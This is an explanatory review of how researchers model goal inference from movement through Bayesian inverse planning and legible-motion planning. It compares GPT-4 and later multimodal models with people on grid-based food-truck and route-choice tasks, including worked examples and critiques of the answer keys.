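# Testing Whether Multimodal Language Models Infer Intentions from Movement, and Comparing Them with People

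## How a route reveals a goal

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what another agent wants, believes or intends. One narrow part of it is inferring a goal from movement. An observer watches an agent's route, which is the sequence of positions it passes through, and works out which place, object or outcome the agent is trying to reach. Researchers also call the route a trajectory or a path, and most use "intention" and "goal" interchangeably. This ability is narrow enough to test with some precision, because a map, a starting point and a list of moves can contain everything the observer needs. A formula can then measure how strongly the moves support each goal.

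### From moving shapes to inverse planning

For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) made a film of about two and a half minutes by moving cardboard shapes across a lit glass plate and photographing them one frame at a time. In the film, a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around, into and out of a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. They asked 34 undergraduate women to write down what happened. Only one described moving shapes, though she too called the large triangle "he" near the end. The other 33 described living beings, nearly always people, and 19 told a connected story, often about two men and a girl.

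Heider and Simmel told a second group of 36 to treat the shapes as persons. Of these, 35 called the large triangle aggressive or something close to it, and 33 thought the disc went into the house to get away from the fight. They wanted to know which features of the motion produced which reading, not whether the readings were correct. Their explanations were tentative. They suggested, for instance, that the large triangle seems to win because it hits more often and drives the small one backwards. Researchers still build on the film. Ying, Huang and colleagues (2026) remade it with simulated physics in *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics*.

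Much later, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) proposed a quantitative rule in *Action understanding as inverse planning*. They compared the problem to vision. A graphics program produces an image from a scene, and vision works back from the image to the scene. Similarly, an agent plans a route to reach a goal, and an observer infers the goal by asking which one would make the route a sensible plan, which they call inverse planning.

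Inferring a goal from a route rests on the assumption that agents move efficiently towards what they want, given what they believe about their surroundings. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the principle of rationality. Without some such assumption, a route reveals almost nothing about the goal, because an agent indifferent to distance could cross any square on the way to any goal. Infants seem to make a similar assumption. Baker and colleagues cite experiments by the developmental psychologists Gergely and Csibra in which babies aged six to twelve months watched simple shapes move, and expected a shape to keep taking the most efficient route to its goal even after the surroundings changed.

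### The two formulas

An earlier conference paper, Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2007), *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*, sets out the calculation in symbols. In slightly simplified notation, the first formula is Bayes' rule:

P(goal | route, world) ∝ P(route | goal, world) × P(goal | world)

The "world" is the layout of the walls and possible goals. The middle term is the probability that an agent with that goal would take this route, calculated by multiplying the probabilities of the route's individual steps. The last term is the prior, the probability of the goal before the agent has moved. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer calculates the right-hand side for every possible goal, then divides each result by the total so that the probabilities add up to one.

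The second formula gives the probability of a step:

P(step | position, goal, world) ∝ exp(β × value of the step)

Here exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. A step's value is minus the length of the shortest path to the goal that starts with that step, so steps that leave a short way to go have high values. The number β sets how strictly the agent sticks to its best option. At β = 0 it steps at random, and at a high β it almost never leaves the shortest path. This softened assumption lets an observer interpret the route of an agent that wanders a little.

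### Two goals on a grid

Suppose an agent stands at (0,0) on an open grid and may want A at (4,0) or B at (0,4). Each goal has a prior of 0.5, and β is 1. The agent can step right, left, up or down. Let the value of a step be minus the number of steps that would still remain after it. (The step itself costs the same in every direction, so leaving that cost out changes nothing.)

The agent steps right, to (1,0). If its goal is A, that step leaves 3 steps to go and each of the other moves leaves 5, so the probability of stepping right is e⁻³ / (e⁻³ + 3e⁻⁵), or 0.711. If its goal is B, stepping right is one of the three moves that leave 5 steps, so its probability is e⁻⁵ / (e⁻³ + 3e⁻⁵), or 0.096. Because the priors are equal, they cancel, and the probability that the goal is A becomes 0.711 / (0.711 + 0.096), or 0.88.

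Then it steps right again, to (2,0). If the goal is A, the probability of this step is 0.711, as before. If the goal is B, the probability is lower than last time, because two moves from (1,0) now lead towards B (left and up) and share most of the probability.

| Step | Probability if the agent wants A | Probability if it wants B | A's probability after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) to (1,0) | 0.711 | 0.096 | 0.88 |
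| (1,0) to (2,0) | 0.711 | 0.060 | 0.99 |

These figures depend on β, which the map does not determine. The first step would raise the probability of A to only 0.73 if β were 0.5, but to 0.98 if β were 2.

If walls enclose the start above, below and to the left and continue as a corridor, the only way out runs through (1,0) to (2,0). The agent makes the same two moves. The first has a probability of 1 whichever goal the agent wants, since no other move exists. At (1,0) it can go on or turn back, and going on brings it one step nearer to both goals, because the way to B also leads out through the corridor. This move is therefore equally probable under either goal, so the probability of A stays at 0.5, although the same two moves were strong evidence for A on open floor. This result requires measuring the remaining distance in steps that the agent can walk. If the count ignored the walls, the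 second step would appear to be evidence for A.

### How closely people follow the model

Baker and colleagues tested this kind of case in 2009. Sixteen people watched a dot, described as an alien, move through a grid 17 squares wide and 9 high. Three letters marked the possible goals, with A in the upper right corner and B in the lower right, and a wall rose from the bottom edge. The animation paused partway, and viewers rated how likely each goal was. When the wall was solid, an alien bound for A or B had to go over the top of it, and people gave the two goals similar ratings until the dot had passed the wall. When the wall had a gap and the dot went around anyway, people lowered B's rating early, because an alien that wanted B would have cut through the gap. Later, when the latest moves fitted A and B equally well, people still rated A nearly twice as likely as B because of the earlier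 detour.

The paper compares several versions of the model, which differ in what a goal can be. In its opening example, a woman walks down a street, stops, turns and runs back. She may be pursuing a single goal erratically, she may have changed her mind, or she may have finished an errand on the way to somewhere else. Each explanation corresponds to a version of the model. A fourth, competing model uses only the most recent move and picks the goal it points to. The table gives each one's correlation with people's average answers in three experiments. People rated the goal as the route unfolded, rated it afterwards for an earlier moment, or predicted the agent's next route from past ones.

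| Version | As the route unfolds | Looking back | Predicting the next route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Errand on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In the first experiment, the last-move rule's correlation with people's judgments comes within a hundredth of the best model's. The two give the same answer on most routes, so a high correlation by itself is weak evidence that anyone is inverting a plan. The case for inverse planning depends on a small set of trials with the gap, where the latest moves fitted A and B equally well and only the earlier part of the route distinguished them. On these trials people used the whole route, while the last-move rule gave the two goals nearly the same rating. When the next move pointed clearly to the other goal, people quickly switched to it,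 as both the last-move rule and the version with changing goals predict. Another difficulty is that no single version of inverse planning fits best throughout. Baker and colleagues suggest that people pick whichever kind of goal best explains all the routes they have seen, and a calculation of which version best explains each set of routes is consistent with that idea. But this makes inverse planning a family of models, so researchers have to say which one they are testing.

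In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) extended the model from agents that see everything to agents that see only part of their surroundings and must search, a setting called partial observability. In their main scenario, which researchers have since turned into a test for language models, a student leaves an office to find lunch. A Korean food truck stands in the near parking spot, and a building hides the far one. The student walks past the Korean truck, looks behind the building, sees a Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one. People conclude that the student most wanted Mexican food and had expected to find it behind the building, although there is no Mexican truck in the scene.

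To reach that answer, the model must also include what the agent can see from where it stands and how that changes its beliefs before it chooses a step. The observer then infers beliefs and desires together. Across 73 scenarios, the model's predictions correlated with the average ratings of 16 people at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. When walking took no effort in the model, the correlations fell to 0.75 and 0.10, which is fairly direct evidence that observers expect agents to move efficiently. When the model instead assumed that the agent already knew where every truck stood, they were 0.72 and roughly zero.

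Two details weaken the result somewhat. A rule that used only cues from the motion did as well as the full model on beliefs (0.77), though it did worse on desires (0.62) and needed ten weights fitted to the data. The full model's fit for desires also comes almost entirely from differences between seven broad types of scenario. Within a type, its predictions were almost unrelated to people's ratings.

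More recent work has extended the approach beyond grid worlds. Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, added a penalty for social discomfort, so that sharing a burrito bite for bite means something different between colleagues than between lovers. In six experiments with 1,554 people reading short stories, the model's predictions correlated with average judgments at about 0.99. Shah, Saeed and colleagues (2026), in *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans*, object that earlier models treat the agent as a point. That works for giving directions to a landmark, but not for someone in a wheelchair, whose route depends on the terrain. Their model gives the agent a jointed body and simulates gravity. It matched people's judgments about block-building and obstacle courses better than simple heuristics or ChatGPT 5.0, an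 OpenAI model since superseded. Both groups keep the central idea that observers work back from an action to the plan behind it.

### Where people depart from it

The full calculation takes a lot of computation because the observer has to consider, for each goal, every plan that could reach it, including plans the agent has passed up. In *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations with Plan Predictability Bias*, Nakahashi and Yamada (2018) argue that people cannot do this when there are many plans. In their example, a robot collects parts for a key that will open either an orange door or a green one, and there are several copies of each part. Its route so far looks like the start of collecting parts for an orange key. But the robot could have gathered the orange parts by a shorter route, so the full calculation gives the green door as its goal. Nakahashi and Yamada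 expect many people to miss the shorter route and answer orange.

They tested the idea with 47 adults in Japan. An agent on a grid collected parts in a fixed order, and participants saw part of its route and rated four products it might be making. Across nine tasks, the full inverse planning model's correlation with the average ratings was 0.765. A model biased towards plans that are easy to predict from the moves so far reached 0.916. The full model also fit the ratings less well when the agent had more types of part left to collect (correlation −0.71), but the biased model showed no such decline.

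The size of the gap deserves some caution because Nakahashi and Yamada laid out the parts so that the two models would favour different products. That is a sensible way to tell the models apart, but it shows little about how often people and the full model disagree in ordinary cases. Nine tasks of one kind are also weak evidence for a trend. People differed from one another too, and a few followed the full model more closely than the biased one.

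The direction of the finding is still plausible. Chen and colleagues note that others have proposed simpler strategies because the computation is so demanding, and their own model compares only a handful of alternative actions. On a small map with few plans, the formula's answer will usually match the average person's. When many plans remain open, the two can differ, and the test designer has to decide which to treat as correct.

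### What a multimodal language model takes in and puts out

A multimodal language model accepts images or video as well as text. Many papers call it a vision-language model. In a typical design, software cuts a picture into patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers, which enters the model alongside the words of the question. The model then produces text, one fragment at a time. For a route task, the input is a question preceded by a written description or a picture of the grid with the moves marked. The output is the name of one goal, a ranking, or a rating for each goal, depending on the question. A correct answer alone does not show whether the model took the walls or the untaken routes into account.

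People can answer the same question about the same grid in the same form, so their answers can be compared with a model's item by item. The prior and β in the formulas have no correct values that a designer could look up, and Baker and colleagues set β in their 2017 model by fitting it to participants' judgments. When a route leaves two goals open, the average human rating is therefore the most natural standard for how far a model should lean towards one of them. Human ratings are nearly the only standard for Heider and Simmel's triangles, which were pieces of cardboard with no goals. Ying and colleagues could check answers against the goals programmed into their animated shapes, but they also compared a vision-language model with human viewers.

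A language model's judgments about an agent can match people's and still be wrong. Baker and colleagues suspect that people overestimate one another's rationality. If so, a model that closely matched human judgments would make the same mistake.

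## Building a grid task in which the route settles the answer

A designer can choose a task's rules so that each route supports one definite conclusion. A program can then check the answers, so the designer doesn't have to rely on human ratings as the standard. *Evaluating and Modeling Social Intelligence* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the food-truck scenario this way. In its version, called Inverse Reasoning, a student crosses a small campus looking for lunch. The solver, a person or a language model, gets the whole route and works out how the student ranks the trucks.

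The student has to be simulated. Nobody can look up what a real pedestrian wanted or believed, and many combinations of wants and beliefs could produce the same walk. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, argue that without this information, nobody can tell a system that infers mental states from one that has learned only which behaviour tends to go with which. They simulate pedestrians who choose among 24 places, and they set each pedestrian's preferences and beliefs about which places are open. (They use the routes to train a neural network, not to test a language model.)

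### The rules of the campus

The campus is a five-by-five grid with walls and four parking slots. Four of the five food trucks (X, Y, Z, M and N) come on any given day, and in the examples here N is always absent. The student sees only the eight cells around its own. Its preference order, a ranking of the five trucks from most to least wanted, has no ties and stays the same throughout.

The student has to search because it can't see the whole campus. If it could, it would walk straight to the truck it liked best of the four there, and the route would show that preference but nothing about N. Searching also takes the student past trucks, and each one it leaves behind is evidence. The solver has to track what the student knew at each step, which is usually less than the solver knows.

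Because one truck is absent, the student may want something that is not on the map, so the solver cannot always identify the favourite from where the route ends. It also matters that exactly one truck is missing. In the original version by Baker and colleagues, there were three trucks and two parking spots, and a spot could stay empty. If the student looked behind the building and found the far spot empty, two trucks were missing, and people's ratings did not indicate which of the two it had hoped for. When four of five trucks are present, a student that has seen all four knows which one is missing.

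Strict and stable preferences rule out two other explanations for turning back. A student that liked two trucks equally might pass one and return to it for no particular reason, and a student whose tastes changed halfway might return because it now wanted something else.

The answers also depend on how the student searches. The student takes its overall favourite truck as soon as it finds that truck. Otherwise, it keeps looking until it has seen all four trucks, then takes the one it likes best, however far back that one is.

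### Three types of route

These rules allow three types of route, each with its own answer key, which is the response the designers count as correct. Braces enclose trucks whose order relative to one another is still unknown. Five trucks can be ranked in 120 ways, and the fourth column shows how many of those rankings fit the route.

| Type | What the student does | Answer key | Rankings left | Items |
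|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate | Takes M before it has seen all four trucks | M > {X, Y, Z, N} | 24 | 283 |
| Last | Sees all four and takes Y, the last one it found | Y > {X, Z, M}, N open | 30 | 86 |
| Previsited | Sees all four and goes back to Z | N > Z > {X, Y, M} | 6 | 118 |

On an Intermediate route, the student stops at truck M while some trucks are still out of sight. It would have kept going if it had preferred another truck, so M is its favourite. The route doesn't show how it ranks the other four, because the student never had to choose between them.

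Two explanations fit a Last route. Y may be the student's favourite and have turned up last by chance. Or N may be the favourite, in which case the student searched for it, realised on finding the fourth truck that N had not come, and settled for Y. Either way, the student prefers Y to X, Z and M, but N could be anywhere in the ranking. The key leaves out that the two explanations are not equally likely. Of the 30 rankings that fit, 24 have Y first and 6 have N first, so Y is the favourite with a probability of 0.8 if all rankings were equally likely at the start and the student's tastes did not affect the order of its search.

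A Previsited route reveals the most about the student's preferences. The student saw Z but walked on, and it did not take X, Y or M when it saw them, so its favourite must be N, which is not on the map. It then went back to Z, so it prefers Z to X, Y and M.

### One item, step by step

Wang and colleagues give a sample item from their zero-shot test, in which the solver sees no worked example. In the map below, A is the student, # is a wall and a dot is open ground. Positions give the column, then the row, counting from the top left corner.

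```
     0  1  2  3  4
0    .  .  .  M  .
1    .  .  X  .  #
2    .  .  #  .  #
3    Z  .  #  Y  #
4    A  .  .  .  .
```

The student starts at (0,4), directly below Z, so it sees Z immediately. It walks away to the right, which rules out Z as the favourite. At (2,4) it sees Y diagonally above and turns back, which rules out Y. It then goes up the second column from the left and sees X from (1,2). Two moves later it stands on X's cell, (2,1), and takes nothing, which rules out X too.

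From (2,1) it sees M, the fourth truck, and can conclude that N has not come. It walks through (2,0) to M and takes it. This is a Last route, so the key is M > {X, Y, Z} with N open. The final moves cannot show whether M or N is the favourite, because a student that wanted N most and M second would have walked the same way.

In the text version, each position comes with a note of which trucks the student can see from there and which it remembers. The solver therefore does not have to work out what was in view, which is much of the difficulty of partial observability. The solver still has to notice that the question is about five foods although only four appear on the map. The image version adds a picture.

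### How a program makes the items

The program places the walls, the trucks and the student at random, and repeats this until the scene passes a validity check. It draws one of the 120 rankings at random and moves the student with a greedy search, which considers only nearby moves. Logical rules then convert the route into an answer key.

The key is usually less specific than the ranking the program started from. If the student's ranking is X > Z > M > N > Y and the student finds X early, the key is X > {Y, Z, M, N}, and a solver who guessed the full ranking would not match it. Doering and colleagues instead trained their network on the preferences and beliefs they had assigned to each pedestrian. That makes sense for their network, which also receives many earlier routes by the same pedestrian. A solver who sees only one route can fairly be graded only on what that route shows.

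Random generation produces mostly Intermediate items. The student's favourite truck is on campus four days out of five. If the trucks come into view one at a time, the favourite is the last one found on a quarter of those days, and on the other three quarters the student stops early. The expected share of Intermediate routes is therefore 60%, and the actual share is 58% (283 of 487). Only the 118 Previsited items, about a quarter of the set, require the solver to conclude that the student most wanted a truck that was not there.

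### Three ways to score an answer

Wang and colleagues scored each answer in three ways: by the top choice alone (Favorite), by the order of the four trucks on campus (Visible), and by the entire order, including N (Strict). The table gives the share of correct answers for GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and for people who got the same text. Both also took a one-shot test, which included one solved Previsited item and an explanation of its answer.

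| | Favorite | Visible | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, zero-shot | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| People, zero-shot | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4, one-shot | 0.91 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| People, one-shot | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Fixed rule: the truck taken beats all others | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.33 |

The last row, which is not from the paper, gives the calculated score for a solver that ignores the search and always answers that the student prefers the truck they took to the other four. The calculation weights the three route types equally because GPT-4's overall Strict scores match the plain average of its scores on each type. The rule gives the right favourite on Intermediate routes and the wrong one on Previsited routes. If the scoring counts the truck taken as the favourite on Last routes, the rule is right there too and scores two thirds on Favorite, not far below GPT-4 or people in the zero-shot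 test.

The rule is always right on Visible, because the student takes the best truck on campus on every type of route. Neither GPT-4 nor people came close to that accuracy, so they must have lost points for some reason that has little to do with the absent truck. They may have ranked trucks that the key leaves unordered, for instance by giving the lowest ranks to the trucks the student passed first. So Visible partly tests whether solvers know when to leave trucks unordered.

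Strict is the only one of the three that requires the solver to distinguish all the route types. GPT-4 scored 0.21 on it zero-shot, lower than the fixed rule. People did better but still missed more than half of the answers. GPT-4-Turbo scored 0.10, and GPT-3.5-Turbo scored zero.

### What the solved example changed

One solved example almost doubled GPT-4's Strict score, from 0.21 to 0.41. The scores by type show where the gain came from.

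| Strict score after one Previsited example | GPT-4 | People given text |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| Last | 0.00 | 0.46 |
| Previsited | 0.92 | 0.86 |

GPT-4 got none of the Previsited items right before the example, but did slightly better on them than people afterwards. Its average score on the other two types fell from 0.31 to about 0.17. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-4's performance may not come from a deep understanding of other minds, and they support this interpretation with an experiment on a small model they trained.

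Tests with more examples followed the same pattern. When Wang and colleagues added a solved Intermediate item, GPT-4's score on Intermediate routes rose to about 0.7, but its Previsited score dropped to about 0.6. When they also added a Last item, it began to get about half of the Last routes right, but its Previsited score dropped again, to about 0.3. GPT-4 seems to have learned what each type of answer looks like without reliably telling which type fits a given route. If it had understood the student's search rule from the first explanation, seeing other types should not have made it worse at Previsited routes.

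The contrast with people is less clear than Wang and colleagues suggest. They write that people improved on all three types after the example, but in the text version, only the improvement on Previsited routes was statistically significant (p = 0.015, compared with 0.12 for Last and 0.54 for Intermediate). Each person answered only two questions after the example, so the study could easily have missed a real improvement on the other types. Still, the evidence that people given text generalised from the example is weak. People got about half of the Last items right and GPT-4 got none, which is better evidence for a difference.

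### Later models

These results are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-4 is several generations old, and nobody seems to have published a retest of the 487 items with newer models.

Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) ran the closest later test in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*. They gave GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model that is also dated by now, a description of connected rooms containing a Chinese, a Mexican and a Japanese restaurant, any of which might be closed. Someone starts where only the Chinese restaurant is visible, walks on until they can see that the Japanese one is closed, then goes back and eats Chinese food. This is much like a Previsited route, with a closed restaurant in place of the missing truck, and the preference order that fits best is Japanese, Chinese, Mexican.

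GPT-4o had to divide its confidence among 20 hypotheses about the person's tastes. In the zero-shot test it gave the correct one 1.2%, less than the 5% an even split would have given it. Telling GPT-4o to think step by step raised this to 11.9%. Gelpí and colleagues then had GPT-4o estimate how likely each move would be under each hypothesis and used a program to combine the estimates with Bayes' rule, which raised the figure to 48.4%. GPT-4o could therefore supply much of what the inference needed, and it failed mainly when it had to do the whole calculation at once. There are no human answers to compare with on this task.

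More recent models have done much better on a different kind of test. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues had models move objects and characters between rooms and containers to give a character a particular belief. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the human participants. This does not show how GPT-5 would do on the campus task, because planning how to give someone a belief is different from inferring a preference from a route, but it is a good reason not to assume that GPT-4's failures still apply. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (2025) also compares newer systems with people on Baker and colleagues' own scenarios.

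### What if the student minds walking?

The answer keys assume that distance does not matter to the student. Wang and colleagues state this assumption, and they set the student's sensitivity to cost to zero in their mathematical model of the task. Distance does matter to real people looking for lunch, so a solver who imagines a more ordinary student can reason soundly and reach a different answer.

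Suppose the student values the five trucks at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and each step subtracts 0.5. The student is standing next to its second favourite and has seen no other truck. Three of the remaining four trucks are on campus, so its favourite is there with a probability of 3/4. Finding it would raise the value of lunch by 2, so searching adds 1.5 on average, which three steps would cancel out. If the student expects to walk further than that, it should stop where it is. This produces an Intermediate route, and the key wrongly ranks the second favourite first.

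Last routes have the same problem. A student that finds Y at the end of a long walk may take it to avoid walking back to Z, even if it likes Z a little better. The key for Previsited routes is much more reliable, because a dislike of walking strengthens its conclusion. A student that dislikes walking would leave Z only if it hoped for something better, and would come all the way back only if Z was clearly better than the trucks nearby. The key fails only if the student likes to look at everything before it chooses, as many people do at a market. Such a student could pass its favourite, see the rest and return, and the key would wrongly put N first.

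Human observers seem to take distance into account, since the model that left out the effort of walking fit their judgments less well. Baker and colleagues also found that people drew weaker conclusions about a student's tastes when the student went straight to the nearest truck than when the student first checked the far spot. A cautious observer of an Intermediate route might therefore reasonably doubt that the first acceptable truck is the favourite.

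This may explain some of the mistakes that people made under Strict scoring. After the example, people given text did best on Previsited routes, where the answer key is safest, and worst on Last routes, where the key requires them to leave N open although Y is probably the favourite. But the example was a Previsited route, which would produce much the same pattern, and Wang and colleagues did not ask people why they gave their answers. Their figures therefore don't show whether people failed to make the inference or made a sensible one about a different kind of student.

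A designer can remove most of this doubt by telling the solver how the student searches. Wang and colleagues do not mention in their printed sample prompt that distance is irrelevant. Baker and colleagues, by contrast, told participants in their second experiment that the agent liked food cart A best, then B, then C, and would always search until it found the best cart that was open. A and B might be closed, but C was always open. Participants could not see the carts and had to infer each cart's location from the route.

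On one route, the agent looked at the north spot, went on until it could see the west spot, then returned to the north spot and ate there. The north cart cannot be A, because the agent would have eaten there immediately if A was open and would not have come back if it was closed. It cannot be C either, because the agent would settle for C only after finding both other carts closed, and it had seen at most one of them. So B is in the north. The agent gave up on A after seeing the west spot, so A must be there and closed. Participants overwhelmingly chose this arrangement. The reasoning is at least as long as on a Previsited route, but participants knew the rule it depends on.

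## The reverse task: choosing a route that shows an observer one's goal

In the second task by Wang and colleagues, the solver chooses a route instead of interpreting one. A student knows where restaurants X and Y are and wants to eat at X, not Y. The student wants an onlooker to realise as early and as clearly as possible that X is the goal, and then wants to get there soon. The solver picks the student's route from four options.

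Wang and colleagues call this Inverse Inverse Planning, because the student chooses a route based on what an onlooker doing inverse planning will conclude from it.

### From robot arms to animated cheese

Roboticists worked on this problem first. Suppose a person and a robot are clearing a table and two cups remain. The person needs to know early which cup the robot is reaching for. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties that can conflict. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect, and legible if it lets an observer who doesn't know the goal work it out. An arm that reaches straight for the right-hand cup is predictable, but for much of the way it could be heading for either cup. If it swings out to the right first, it travels further, but the observer can tell sooner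 which cup it is reaching for.

Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Generating Legible Motion*, turned this into a score that a program can maximise:

legibility = Σ f(t) × P(true goal | route up to time t) / Σ f(t)

This is the average probability that the observer gives to the true goal over the whole movement. The weight f(t) is the time still left, so early moments count most. More recent software can also generate paths that are deliberately less legible. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a path generator with a setting that runs from −1 (most ambiguous) through 0 (predictable) to 1 (most legible).

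*Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (Chandra, Li and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to storytelling, and Wang and colleagues adapted their task from it. In one set of animations, a robot and a living cube of cheese move around a kitchen grid. The cheese wants to reach a coloured tile, and the robot may want to help it, hinder it or neither. A program simulates a viewer who does inverse planning. To depict a helpful robot, the program searches for a sequence of moves that keeps the simulated viewer confident at every turn that the robot is helpful.

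They then showed animations to 98 people and asked what the robot was doing. The table gives the share of answers that matched the intended relationship.

| Intended relationship | Moves chosen for the viewer | Characters simply pursue their goals |
|---|---|---|
| Helping | 73% | 6% |
| Hindering | 62% | 29% |
| Indifference | 73% | 75% |

A robot that simply pursues its goals often looks indifferent even when it is programmed to help, for instance because the cheese reaches its tile unaided. The comparison somewhat favors the method, though, because the program also chose the starting positions and which of the cheese's unreliable moves succeeded. Some of the gain may come from those choices.

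The same method can create a false impression. Chandra and colleagues animated a jointed figure that dragged a light box uphill while pretending to struggle. In 68.6% of their judgments, the 35 viewers called this box heavier than one that weighed five times as much.

*Showing versus doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) reports two experiments in which people also systematically changed their actions when teaching a task rather than just performing it.

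### Orders of theory of mind

Wang and colleagues classify this kind of reasoning by how many minds it nests inside one another. On their campus, the orders look like this:

- **Zero-order:** the student wants X and walks there, without considering anyone else's mind.
- **First-order:** the onlooker thinks that the student wants X.
- **Second-order:** the student thinks that the onlooker thinks the student wants Y, and changes course to correct this.

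Choosing a route for an onlooker needs second-order reasoning, while the food-truck task needs first-order reasoning. Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, make the same argument about robots and add that the observer judges a robot's actions by what the observer believes the robot can do, which may be wrong. To make its goal clear, the robot therefore has to plan using the observer's beliefs about its abilities as well as its own map.

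### Four routes on one map

Wang and colleagues offered ready-made routes because GPT-4 was poor at planning its own on a grid. Programs generated four options for each of 500 maps:

- **Shortest** takes a shortest path to X.
- **Avoidant** stays away from Y, however long that takes.
- **Reversed** goes to Y first and then leaves it for X.
- **Hybrid** makes a small early move meant to point to X, then takes the shortest way from there.

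Below is one of their sample maps, with the same symbols and coordinates as the food-truck map.

```
     0  1  2  3  4
0    #  A  .  .  .
1    #  .  .  #  .
2    .  Y  .  #  .
3    .  .  .  .  .
4    X  .  .  .  .
```

| Route | Path | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest | Down through Y to the bottom row, then left to X | 5 |
| Reversed | Down through Y to (1,3), left, then down to X | 5 |
| Avoidant | Along the top row, down the right edge, back along the bottom row | 11 |
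| Hybrid | One step right, down to the bottom row, then left to X | 7 |

Wang and colleagues prefer Hybrid because they think it requires four abilities: acting rationally, taking the onlooker's perspective, considering what the student could have done instead, and adapting flexibly. They credit Shortest only with rationality, and Avoidant and Reversed with all of these except flexibility. They base this ranking on their analysis of the task and report no experiment in which people watched the routes and guessed the goal, as Chandra and colleagues' viewers did.

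The sample map shows why such an experiment would be useful. Walls block the cells to the left of the student's first two positions, so every five-step path to X runs through Y. Shortest and Reversed are therefore almost the same route on this map, and the definitions don't determine which is which.

It isn't clear that Hybrid is the best signal on this map either. Suppose an onlooker uses Baker and colleagues' formula with β = 1 and initially considers both restaurants equally likely goals. Hybrid's first step, to the right, leads away from both restaurants, so it is equally unlikely under either goal, and the next two steps are also equally probable under both. Only the fourth step, which takes the student past Y, raises the probability of X, from 0.5 to 0.81. On either five-step route, the student reaches Y after two steps and walks on at the third. If the onlooker assumes that a student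 who wanted Y would have stopped to eat, that third step shows that the goal is X. So the five-step routes reveal the goal one step earlier than Hybrid and also arrive two steps earlier.

Hybrid does better if the onlooker thinks that a student bound for X would have to walk around Y. The first step to the right then raises the probability of X to 0.81, and the fourth raises it to 0.99. The best route therefore depends on what the onlooker believes the student can do, which is the complication that Persiani and Hellström describe. The instructions don't say whether a student can walk through a restaurant, but two of the four options go through one. One map cannot show how often this problem arises among the 500.

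### What GPT-4 and people chose

GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo strongly favoured Shortest, while the 75 human participants most often chose Hybrid. On a smaller set of 20 maps, Wang and colleagues also compared GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepted images, with people who saw the pictures.

| Choice on 20 maps | GPT-4V | People |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 50% | 20% |
| Reversed | 35% | 15% |
| Avoidant | 10% | 15% |
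| Hybrid | 5% | 50% |

GPT-4V chose Hybrid once in 20 items, while random guessing would have picked it about five times. The sample is too small for precise percentages, but people chose Hybrid far more often, though still only half the time. In the main study, people's choices also differed significantly between four groups of maps, which Wang and colleagues sorted by the shape of the Hybrid route.

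A solved example had little effect. GPT-4's choices hardly changed, which Wang and colleagues treat as a weakness. They write that people chose Shortest notably less often after seeing the example, but in their own statistical tests the change was not significant for the text version (p = 0.42) or the image version (p = 0.99). The example also gave limited guidance, because it described all four routes and explained what each would signal but did not name the best one.

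### A model with two dials

Wang and colleagues fitted a model of a second-order student to describe these preferences. The model calculates what the onlooker would believe after seeing each route, based on how strongly the route points to X or Y. The student then favours routes that would convince the onlooker, subject to two parameters.

The parameter α sets how strongly the student avoids longer routes. It multiplies a route's weight by exp(−α × length), so at α = 0.5 Hybrid's two extra steps on the sample map would cut its weight to 37% of what it would otherwise be, while at α = 0 they would not change it.

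The parameter β sets how urgent the signal is. (It is unrelated to the β in Baker and colleagues' formula.) A signal at step k is weighted by exp(−βk), so only the first few steps matter much when β is high. When β is low, a student can reveal the goal late, for instance by going to Y and then leaving.

With the values that best fit the average person, the model mainly predicts Hybrid, although individuals varied a lot. With the values that best fit GPT-4, the model predicts a mixture of Shortest and Reversed. These fits summarise the choices in terms of distance and urgency, but they can't show that GPT-4 or a person weighed either one.

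### Does choosing Shortest mean ignoring the onlooker?

Wang and colleagues conclude that the GPT models showed only zero-order social intelligence, while people generally reached the second order or higher. But this is hard to infer from the choices alone. When they varied α and β in their own model and held two other parameters fixed, a student who always reasoned at the second order chose each of the four routes under some settings. Such a student can work out exactly what the onlooker will think and still take the shortest route, because the detour isn't worth the extra walking.

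The instructions are a good reply to this because they make early, unambiguous signalling the primary goal. Arriving quickly is secondary and matters only once the student thinks the onlooker has understood. A solver that follows this ranking should not give up a clearer signal to save two steps. But if a solver does, the reason may be that it failed to follow the instructions, not that it can't model the onlooker. And on maps like the sample, Shortest may be the right answer even under this ranking.

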